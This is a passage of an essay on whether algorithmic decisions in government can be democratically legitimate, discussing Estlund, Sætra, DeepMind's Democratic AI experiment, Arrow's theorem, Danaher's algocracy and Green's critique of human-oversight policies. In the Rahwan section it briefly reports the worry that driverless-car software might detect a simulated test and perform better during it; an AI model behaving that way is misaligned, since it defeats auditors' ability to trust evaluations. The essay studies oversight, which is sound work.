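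This strengthens the mandate in one respect, because voters now know whom to blame. But federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and voters cannot express a view on each one by choosing a president. Judges cannot make up for this. They can decide what "fairly" means in a statute, but they have no ratio to enforce if Congress left the balance to the agency.

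Caputo thinks that AI could help people out of the trap by making complicated decisions easier to examine. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies would have to keep a file on each system, documenting its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and some updates to a model would count as amending the rule it applies. Moving the threshold from 80% to 25% would surely be such an update, so an agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule and could not treat the change as routine maintenance. If somebody with authority reads the file, this would repair the transmission belt where it most often fails.

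### Estlund on rule by those who know best

The argument from results avoids all this by making the mandate less important. Its oldest version holds that wise people should rule because they would rule well. David Estlund calls such a system *epistocracy*, and Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for it into three premises:

1. There are true standards, independent of any voting procedure, for judging political decisions.
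2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

Authority here means the moral power to create obligations by giving commands. Many democrats reject the first premise by treating political questions as matters of preference, or the second by holding that political knowledge is evenly spread. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, notes that Estlund finds neither reply conclusive.

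Estlund accepts the first premise because it requires very little. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and a policy can be better or worse for that reason. The second premise is also modest. It requires only that some people judge these matters better than others, not that anyone is infallible or even that people could agree on who knows best. It is also compatible with moral equality, because people can be owed equal respect even though upbringing and education have left some of them with better political judgment.

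Estlund rejects the third premise and proposes instead that nobody has authority over another person without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist's objection to equal rights, for example, has no moral weight, so it doesn't qualify and cannot defeat a justification. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will directly, it would not follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

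If someone proposes putting a particular group in charge because it knows best, some people with qualified points of view will disagree that it does. Estlund calls claims that one group knows better "invidious comparisons", and holds that they cannot justify political authority, even when they are true. John Danaher later extended the argument from wise people to algorithms.

One objection is that democracy should fail the same test, because people also disagree about whether majority rule produces good decisions. Estlund answers that an invidious comparison needs more justification because it sets some people over others in a way that universal suffrage does not. If nobody can justify a claim to authority, then by default nobody has it.

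Results still matter in Estlund's theory. If fairness were enough, a coin toss could replace an election, since nobody would have more influence over the result than anyone else, but hardly anyone would accept this. Estlund compares democracy with a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are recognisably better than chance at separating the guilty from the innocent. Democracy likewise needs some tendency to reach good decisions, and people with very different views must be able to recognise that tendency.

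A welfare model could conceivably meet a similar standard for a narrow task such as finding arithmetic mistakes in payments, because people of almost any political outlook could check its record and agree that it does well. They could not reach the same agreement about a model that decides who deserves suspicion.

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Estlund has answered the wrong argument. As quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet, however good it would be. But his case for epistocracy is about taking power away from people who use it badly. He argues that incompetent voters impose their choices on everybody else, and that those who suffer the effects can reasonably ask what gives those voters the right. An Amsterdam applicant could ask the same about a caseworker who makes wrongful accusations.

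This is a good reason to remove a bad decision-maker, human or not, but it does not determine what should replace it, and someone would have to write the test of competence. This hardly matters when the failure is glaring, but when the failure depends on which definition of fairness one prefers, people will again dispute who knows best.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) question whether people must choose between democracy and expert rule. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is itself a form of rule by the knowledgeable, and that it escapes the usual objections to such rule, about disagreement and which social groups would end up in charge. Their argument makes sense for elected representatives, since everyone had an equal vote in choosing them. It is harder to extend to a data scientist three appointments below them, whom no voter chose for good judgment about suspicion and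 fairness.

### Sætra's magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines a society that finds a box that takes goals and constraints and produces policies. Nobody can work out how it reasons, but rigorous tests show that its policies achieve the goals far better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. Sætra argues that the society should use it, on three premises. Policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The best policies by that standard should be put into effect. In certain areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding such policies.

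Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, but assumed the third premise to test the political argument. Five objections remain: people may need political activity to flourish, they may not accept a government they take no part in, machines lack morality, nobody can see how the AI reasons, and nobody is clearly responsible for what it does.

Sætra replies to the first two objections that people could still debate what kind of society they want, a debate that might be easier to join than one about tax schedules. The claim that computers should never make decisions affecting people's wellbeing would rule out existing uses in bail and lending, and even brake assistance in cars. On the objection about hidden reasoning, politicians already rely on experts whose work they cannot follow, and they judge that work by its effects. Responsibility could lie with the system's producers or with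 a human council.

The replies about hidden reasoning and responsibility seem weaker for individual cases than for policy. A finance minister can judge a tax system by its effects on the economy. But if a system takes away a woman's benefits, she needs to know the reasons in order to contest the decision, and the system's good average results do not provide them.

Sætra insists that people keep the power to decide their society's fundamental values and direction through a democratic process. Sætra also says there must be ways to monitor the system, override it and do without it, and gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many models trained on normal behaviour had problems. Supervision matters even more because real systems, unlike the box, come from companies that mostly want to make a profit. According to a University of Oslo page on Sætra's work, Sætra also concludes that if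 human involvement in politics matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

With these limits, the proposal is Christiano's division of labour with a much better expert, rather than a pure argument from results, and it has the same weak point as Christiano's. One of Sætra's own examples is a system that controls traffic lights and speed limits to improve traffic flow while minimising casualties. Suppose one plan would save drivers 100,000 hours a year compared with another, but cause one more serious injury. Knowing that the public values both safety and mobility does not settle which plan the box should choose. The choice depends on whether avoiding the injury is worth more than 100,000 hours, and few voters have ever been asked that, so the people who enter the goals into the box will have to supply the answer.

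### Agreeing on what counts as better

A claim that one procedure produces better decisions than another needs a measure of "better". Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for determining what goal a system governing society should optimise. They add that reducing social life to a single goal may be a gross oversimplification.

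People do not always need to agree on a single measure of results. Sætra would welcome a system that improves efficiency and leaves other aspects of political life as they were. If a new model finds more errors, troubles fewer innocent people and treats every group at least as well, then someone who cares only about fraud and someone who cares only about fairness can both support it. No one has to decide how much weight each goal deserves, because the new model is better under any weighting. The argument from results is most convincing in such cases, and anyone who still demanded a public consultation would need to explain what it could add.

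Few real systems come out ahead however their effects are weighted. If Amsterdam's Smart Check had found more errors than caseworkers did, the city would still have had to decide whether finding them was worth the bias that returned in the pilot. The comparison also covers only the effects that somebody measured. If nobody recorded how many eligible people stopped applying because they feared an investigation, a policy that frightened them away could look like an improvement on every measure.

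### Unaided officials make value choices too

A strong reply from defenders of both arguments is that critics compare the algorithm with an ideal official who does not exist. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented errors and biases in human judgment and group decisions, some of which have led to major tragedies. Officials also make value choices when they decide without an algorithm. A caseworker who investigates files with a 50% chance of error but not those with a 30% chance implicitly treats a missed error as between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. The caseworker has probably never thought of it in those terms, and a colleague may weigh the two mistakes quite differently.

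No legislature approved those figures either. Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might serve both expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice. He suggests that the mathematical properties of algorithms might make them "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". A minister can set the bar at 80% for every applicant in the country, whereas a memo asking thousands of caseworkers to be less suspicious will have uneven effects.

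This argument is correct but incomplete, and it should worry anyone who thinks that keeping a person in the loop preserves the public's values. An algorithm applies the ratio it is given, whoever set it. If the legislature set it, the algorithm may well carry out the public's decision better than caseworkers would. But if a data analyst set it, the algorithm carries out the analyst's decision just as consistently, without the caseworkers' varied judgments to soften it. A harsh ratio therefore affects everyone, not only the people who come to one harsh caseworker's desk.

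The written ratio has an advantage in that people can argue about it if the agency publishes it. Fear of helping fraudsters may be a good reason for the DWP to keep its model's warning signs confidential, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how many innocent claimants the department is willing to investigate for each error it finds. A parliament could debate that number and vote on it. If it has no time to do so for hundreds of systems, an agency could ask the public directly what the number should be.

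## The view that measured public preferences are enough

The benefits office could quickly survey a few thousand residents on how many innocent people it may trouble for each error it finds, put the typical answer into the objective function, and repeat the survey every year. Supporters of this approach argue that a caseworker brings only one person's values to a case, and an election leaves most of the numbers in a model undecided. They think a good survey can ask the public about those numbers, including people who never have a free evening for a public meeting.

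The caseworker would still catch errors, such as a mistyped date of birth. But a caseworker who overrode the model because its threshold seemed harsh would be putting one opinion above several thousand. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the aim as turning "the will of the people" into technical constraints. The tools come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

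### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, begins with the benefits of having a human in the loop. A person can notice when a credit system refuses an adult because of a mistyped age, and the public can hold that person responsible. This is enough when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and all the passengers want to land safely.

Driverless cars are different, because software that protects passengers better may put pedestrians at greater risk. A supervisor can check that a car behaves as its designers intended, but that does not settle how to divide the risk. Rahwan argues that society has to agree on such trade-offs, and on who benefits and who is worse off. He sums up "society in the loop" as a human in the loop plus a social contract, the idea that a government's authority rests on the agreement of the people it governs.

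Part of Rahwan's proposal is to measure public preferences. He and his co-authors had built an online survey that asked people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone, and by 2017 the survey had collected over 30 million decisions. He also suggests gauging public attitudes from social media.

Rahwan only partly holds this view, because he also wants negotiation and monitoring. Stakeholders might settle their differences through a voting rule, or by asking what they would accept if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Auditors would then keep testing the cars on real roads, since software might detect a simulated test and perform better during it. Rahwan also sees much merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning against relying on public opinion in technical matters. Like Christiano, however, he would let experts settle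 the facts, not choose the values.

### The Democratic AI experiment

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a popular rule from people's votes. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, recruited players online in Britain and the United States and put them in groups of four.

In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins, kept some and put the rest into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players. One player, whom the team called the head player, always received 10 coins a round. The other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

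Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The team's three standard rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

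Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so players learn to contribute less and the fund shrinks. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the head player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for how much they give relative to what they have, but the head player in this example loses half of what they put in. In an early experiment, head players contributed less under that rule when the others were poorer.

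Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues therefore used records of earlier games to train neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to imitate human players. They also needed simulated votes. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the player got back relative to the coins they had received. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are a virtual player's total relative payouts under rules $A$ and $B$, the player voted for $A$ with probability

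$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

A virtual player whose total was higher by 1 under $A$, a gain equal to one round's coins, would vote for $A$ about 80% of the time. Another network adjusted a redistribution rule by trial and error to win as many of these votes as possible. The team tested this rule on people, used their games to improve the virtual players, and trained the rule again.

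The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. New groups played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which one to use in a final paid stage.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
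| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the players were. The AI's rule got 64.5% of the votes when everyone started with the same coins, but only 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the difference between the two rules was not reliable. The rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, which looks like a good way to win three votes out of four, but the head player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote. They tended to give the poorer players too little credit for generous contributions.

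These results support the claim that measuring people's preferences works better than guessing them. In a University of Exeter press release (2022), co-author Oliver Hauser went further, saying that the method "ensures that humans remain 'in the loop'" because the AI learned only by maximising human votes. This loop differs from the caseworker's, because people's votes shaped the objective and the rule then ran without anyone approving each payout.

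### Experimental economics or democracy?

After this experiment, *HCMD-zero* (2022) presented a method that relied less on researchers' assumptions, including their ideas about which rival rules to train against. The method started from a random rule and repeated the cycle of voting, imitation and retraining. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives devised by people. But it also describes such research as largely a proof of concept, with designs that are not ready for use on matters such as redistributing wealth.

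Henrik Skaug Sætra, who had imagined the magical decision box, objected to the name "Democratic AI" soon after the experiment appeared. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, he, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh call the work essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy involves more than finding the policy that most people prefer, and also needs leaders who compete for office, organisations that speak for different groups, and deliberation. They warn that using the word "democracy" loosely could make it easier to apply AI to political questions without enough debate, and leave power with the companies that have the data and computers.

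Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original team, cite this criticism and largely accept it. They agree that training AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", one that leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language technology will help people to deliberate as well as vote. Koster and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a majority might use such a method against a minority. They offered the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives would still have to adopt.

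With that limit, the criticism applies more to the label than to the experiment. But the game was an unusually easy case for voting, because each vote was between only two rules, and everyone affected took part and had just tried both. A council that surveys its residents will rarely have those advantages, and even a third option can leave no majority winner.

### Three rules and no winner

Suppose a council wants software to allocate its flats and asks 300 residents which rule should come first: longest wait, greatest medical need or worst overcrowding. The residents form three equal groups.

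| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 residents | Waiting | Medical | Overcrowding |
| 100 residents | Medical | Overcrowding | Waiting |
| 100 residents | Overcrowding | Waiting | Medical |

Waiting beats medical need by 200 votes to 100, because the first and third groups prefer it. Medical need beats overcrowding by 200 to 100, and overcrowding beats waiting by the same margin. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent. Whichever rule the council adopts, two thirds of residents would prefer the same alternative.

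The council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining rule in the second. Whichever rule is left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between waiting and medical need, overcrowding wins the second. The official who sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result without changing any resident's preferences.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no better method of counting avoids this kind of difficulty altogether. Take any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking, whatever those people happen to think. Arrow's theorem shows that it cannot meet all of these conditions:

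- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Breaking the second condition has practical effects. Suppose 60 residents rank waiting first, medical need second and overcrowding third, while 40 rank medical need first, overcrowding second and waiting third. The council uses the Borda count, giving two points for a first place and one for a second. Medical need wins with 140 points to 120 for waiting. If the council drops overcrowding, which nobody ranked first, waiting beats medical need by 60 to 40, even though no resident has changed how they rank the two.

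AI developers already use something close to this method, often without describing it as voting. To train a chatbot, they typically ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a score that predicts their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, this training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding near-copies of one answer can also change the scores of the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that such training applies an implicit voting rule and does not uncover one correct set of preferences.

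Real systems also have to score many options with a limited set of weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can violate even Arrow's first condition. In some cases everyone prefers one answer to another, yet the trained score ranks the second higher, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get this one wrong.

Surveys can still work for some questions. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and some questions produce only orderly ones. Suppose five residents think the benefits office should investigate files above a 20%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of error, and each prefers a threshold closer to their own. The middle answer, 40%, beats any other threshold in a majority vote. It is also hard to manipulate. If the resident who wants 80% exaggerates and answers 100%, the average rises from 45% to 49%,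 but the middle answer stays at 40%. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends methods of this kind for setting numerical thresholds. The case for relying on measured preferences is strongest for such questions, but somebody must first decide that the threshold is the right thing to ask about.

### Whom to ask, what to ask and how to count

Suppose the office surveys 1,000 adults, of whom 100 claim benefits, and offers a choice between thresholds of 25% and 80%. Sixty percent of the 900 non-claimants choose the lower threshold, perhaps because they worry about fraud, and 90% of the claimants choose the higher one. The lower threshold wins by 550 to 450. But the claimants are the people the office will investigate, so it might reasonably count each of their answers three times. The higher threshold then wins by 630 to 570.

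The survey cannot determine which count is right. *AI of the People* notes that treating voters equally, normally one of the most basic requirements in social choice theory, may be inappropriate when a system affects some people far more than others. It leaves open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each group should have.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare ways of combining preferences using choices that real people made about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and chatbot answers. One method chooses the option that solves

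$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

Here $U_n$ is how much person $n$ gains compared with a system that chooses at random, $w_n$ is that person's weight, and $b_n$ is a floor, the minimum gain that person must get. Suppose one policy gives three people gains of 5, 5 and −3, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1. With equal weights and no floor, the first policy is better because its gains add up to 7 rather than 5, but a floor of zero rules it out because the third person's gain is negative.

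In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, both standard training and maximising total welfare left some participants worse off than random choice would have. Floors limited that harm but lowered the average benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave it to others to say who that should be. They add that standard training already sets weights implicitly, through the choice of whose answers to collect.

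The wording of the questions also matters. If half of the respondents prefer a lower threshold and half a higher one, they may all care little, or each half may find the other's choice intolerable. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these situations, but two can under certain conditions. A survey can also cover the wrong decision. *AI of the People* lists earlier decisions on which the public might have views, including whether to build the system at all and which data to use. In Amsterdam, a survey about the threshold for suspicion would not have revealed any support for Hans de Zwart's idea of looking for people who were missing out on benefits.

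Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, shows how much the outcome of a vote can depend on the voting rule. Freedman proposes that a "jury" of small models, each trained on one person's preferences, vote on an AI system's possible answers. As an illustration, Freedman invented people with typical values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had juries of 30 vote on answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under every rule, but mixed juries did so on only one question. When mixed juries voted on gender equality, two of the rules most often selected the 16th-century jury's favourite answer, and the other two selected the 20th-century jury's.

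Freedman wrote those values by hand, so the result shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. The real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied are more encouraging for narrow systems. On kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in a candidate's favour but differed in how strongly they felt about them. When people are that close, a council can choose almost any sensible voting rule without doing much harm. The choice is riskier on a question like welfare fraud, where the people who pay and those under investigation may want opposite things.

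*AI of the People* suggests that a deliberative council, with advice from experts, could decide how much weight each group gets. This is sensible, but it is incompatible with the view that measuring preferences is enough. Using another survey to set the weights would not help, because somebody would have to decide whose answers counted in that survey.

### Preferences before and after hearing others

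Suppose a resident thinks about fraud for ten seconds and says in a survey that the office should investigate any file with a fraud risk above 25%. The resident then meets a claimant who fell behind on rent during a needless investigation, and an investigator who explains which frauds a higher threshold would miss. Afterwards the resident might answer 60%, or might still answer 25% but now be able to tell the claimant why the office should take that risk with other people's rent. In the second case, the survey would not show that the resident's opinion had become a considered judgment.

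The players in the Democratic AI experiment were better informed than most survey respondents, because they had played under both rules for ten rounds. But they chose privately, and nobody had to justify a rule to a player who did worse under it. Freedman's method would update the jury as values shift, which would stop a system from enforcing an earlier generation's opinions, but it can only follow changes of mind that have already happened elsewhere.

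Sætra and colleagues argue that people's preferences may change while they deliberate, and that algorithms that add up preferences arguably cannot account for this. An agency could avoid the problem by surveying people after they had heard from one another, and *AI of the People* accepts that some decisions will need councils or similar bodies where people can learn and debate first. The agency would then be measuring something better than a first reaction, but the improvement would come from the debate.

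## The view that only democratic deliberation will do

Suppose the benefits office hires an excellent caseworker who knows the model's weaknesses, has time to telephone every applicant, and never accepts a score out of habit. Defenders of democratic deliberation would welcome such a person but would still consider this oversight inadequate. The caseworker sees the ten files that the model picked out and none of the ninety it passed over. Nobody elected the caseworker to decide how many innocent people the office may trouble for each error it finds. If the caseworker's overrides slowly changed that number, neither the residents who pay for the benefits nor those who live on them would know enough to object.

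On this view, the public makes a decision by exchanging reasons about it, and one person cannot do that on everyone's behalf, so training the caseworker to judge better would not help. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if all the people it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. He also wants the discussion to actually take place, because taking part is the best way for people to stop others from misreading their interests. A conscientious caseworker who wonders what claimants would say about a rule is still imagining their answers.

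### The threat of algocracy

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) applies this kind of argument to algorithms. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure what people can do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The algorithms do this by collecting and sorting the information that decisions rest on. Danaher uses the word neutrally, and it covers systems with a human in the loop, such as one in which a caseworker opens only the files that a model selects.

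Many people worry that governments collect data about them in secret. Danaher sets that aside and asks what happens when people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision, even if they know what data went into it. His argument, which he models on Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
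2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore, reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the idea that legitimacy depends on both what a procedure achieves and how it treats people. If only results counted, a court could justify cruelty to a witness that produced more accurate evidence, and if only treatment counted, people would have to accept a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions. The premise is therefore weaker than the word "must" suggests. Danaher is willing to weigh lost participation against better results, so he can't mean that every loss of participation makes a decision illegitimate. This is presumably why he speaks of a threat.

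Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the second premise. An algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may end up next to a frying pan. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that government could gradually become like this, because officials would have a good reason to adopt each new system.

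Danaher argues that a claimant needs to know more than the model's general purpose, which is to find claims likely to contain errors. In his view, a state that coerces people must let them examine the factors behind its decisions if it respects them as moral equals, though they need not follow every detail. He accepts that engineers could in principle build systems people understand, but he expects this to be very hard. Companies protect trade secrets, and agencies such as the DWP keep their criteria confidential because they fear that people will cheat. Machine learning produces rules that even programmers cannot always explain, and each program interacts with many others.

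Danaher argues that the system is no more legitimate if its programmers understand it, because people would then live under a small group of experts. He is answering the objection that the real threat in that case may be the programmers and not the algorithm.

Amsterdam's Smart Check fits only half of the second premise. Outsiders could examine the model more easily than a caseworker's hunches, but the elected council learned of it late. A better explanation of the model would not have been enough, because people can understand a system and still have no say in it.

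### Why not dismantle the systems?

The writer Evgeny Morozov urges citizens to politicise the problem and sabotage the systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since data-gathering technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also doubts that it is right, because understaffed tax agencies can use algorithms to find evasion that would otherwise take money from public services.

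Going back to human judgment may also make decisions somewhat less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that some of the majority's unease about automation comes from losing officials who were biased in its favour. Danaher does not fully endorse this, because programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. Amsterdam switched off Smart Check and returned to caseworkers with much the same biases, which shows that a city may gain little by abandoning an automated system.

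### Four ways of keeping people involved

Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep the algorithms and restore participation, starting with human review. He doubts it for two reasons. If nobody can explain how a model reached a score, a reviewer has no basis for questioning it. If somebody can, most citizens and judges will depend on experts for the explanation and will hardly feel confident enough to disagree with them, which would leave the experts in charge. *Beyond transparency* reaches a similar conclusion about two popular kinds of explanation: publishing how a model works, and telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Both are meant to empower individuals but leave them in a problematic state of dependence.

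People already depend on experts to explain tax law and medicine. Danaher regards this dependence as a compromise rather than something to protect, and he expects the gap in knowledge to widen as the organisations that control large datasets learn more than everyone else.

He next considers improving citizens' mental abilities. In earlier work he had suggested drugs or implants that would help people process and remember more information. If everyone had them, experts would lose some of their advantage. But even someone as capable as the most capable people today could not follow a model that draws on billions of pieces of data. The technology might also arrive too late or go only to the rich.

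His third option is "sousveillance", or watching from below, in which citizens record the officials who watch them. A claimant could prove what a caseworker said on the phone, but a recording of the caseworker would not show why the model had selected the claim.

Finally, everyone could have their own algorithm to interpret the government's. This idea was fairly new when Danaher wrote, but Masley notes in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that about a quarter of Americans now say they use chatbots daily. A claimant can ask one to explain a refusal letter. Danaher's objections are less dated than his examples because they concern dependence. Other people build the assistant, and large organisations still hold the data. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too readily. Similarly, an assistant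 might win an appeal for a claimant who understood neither the decision nor the appeal. Danaher also discusses joining computers to the brain, which he considers highly speculative. He adds that people who merged with the system might no longer be the separate individuals whose participation mattered.

His best hope is a law allowing only systems that experts can understand, combined with enhancement to help everyone else keep up with the experts. He is not optimistic about this combination.

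All four remedies try to help a single reviewer or citizen match the machine's abilities. Advocates of deliberation don't need to do this. A claimant who cannot check the model's arithmetic can still discuss with other residents which facts the model should use and how many innocent people it is worth troubling. This seems close to the level of understanding Danaher asks for, and people can reach it without implants.

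### Forty-one policies that depend on a reviewer

Governments have mostly chosen human review anyway. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

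Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they assume reviewers can do the job, but most of the experimental evidence suggests that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. Second, the promise of a reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* is an example of false reassurance. The court let judges passing sentence consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning defeats itself. The scores can improve sentencing only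 by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at them if they may never change one. If the court did not trust the scores, it should have kept them away from judges.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use despite considerable local opposition.

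Even if the detective had caught every false match, the department would still not have answered the residents who did not want the police to scan faces at all. Green argues that good oversight would weaken their position, because the department could point to its careful detectives whenever anyone asked why it had the system. This is a better argument against relying on reviewers than the experiments are, because it would hold no matter how much reviewers improved.

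### Approval before adoption

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes system before using it, in two stages. In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It must ask whether the proposed use crosses a "red line" that no safeguard could excuse, which Green thinks police facial recognition does. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust, given what is at stake:

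| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

At the benefits office, a reliable program could check a payment's arithmetic. Deciding whether an odd bank transfer is suspicious takes discretion, so caseworkers would do that without a model unless the office had evidence that one improved their decisions. The office would get that evidence by testing the model first with ordinary volunteers and then with caseworkers, and it would keep monitoring overrides after launch.

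In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the system until the public, or a body answerable to the public, has approved it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a city department that wants surveillance technology to first report on it to the City Council. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments, and explain how the final version responds to those comments.

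Under the Cambridge procedure, Amsterdam's councillors would have voted on Smart Check before the pilot. They might not have deliberated, though, because a busy council can approve a long report with hardly any discussion. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make public participation robust. Ideally, Green would involve the public earlier, when an agency is deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

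### The non-delegable core

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide some cases by itself. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) try to identify the decisions that governments should never hand over, however capable machines become. This "non-delegable core" contains decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Bail, welfare and child protection cases are typical. A person with authority must take part in making these decisions, not just check the results afterwards.

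In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether machines might judge as well as people do. They argue that someone must bear responsibility for these decisions, and that the public must be able to sanction or remove that person, which it cannot do to an algorithm.

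They expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve, because reviewers find it harder to disagree with a system that is usually right. They call this the accountability–capability paradox. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

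Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules an algorithm follows, so its decisions are already human ones. They reply that the core consists of decisions that rules written in advance do not settle. The second is that one AI system could check another. They reply that this adds a link to the chain of authority, but the chain still does not end in a person who can answer for the result. The third, which they consider the strongest and trace partly to Coglianese and Lehr, is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this entirely, but argue that these gains improve what a system does without establishing who is accountable for it.

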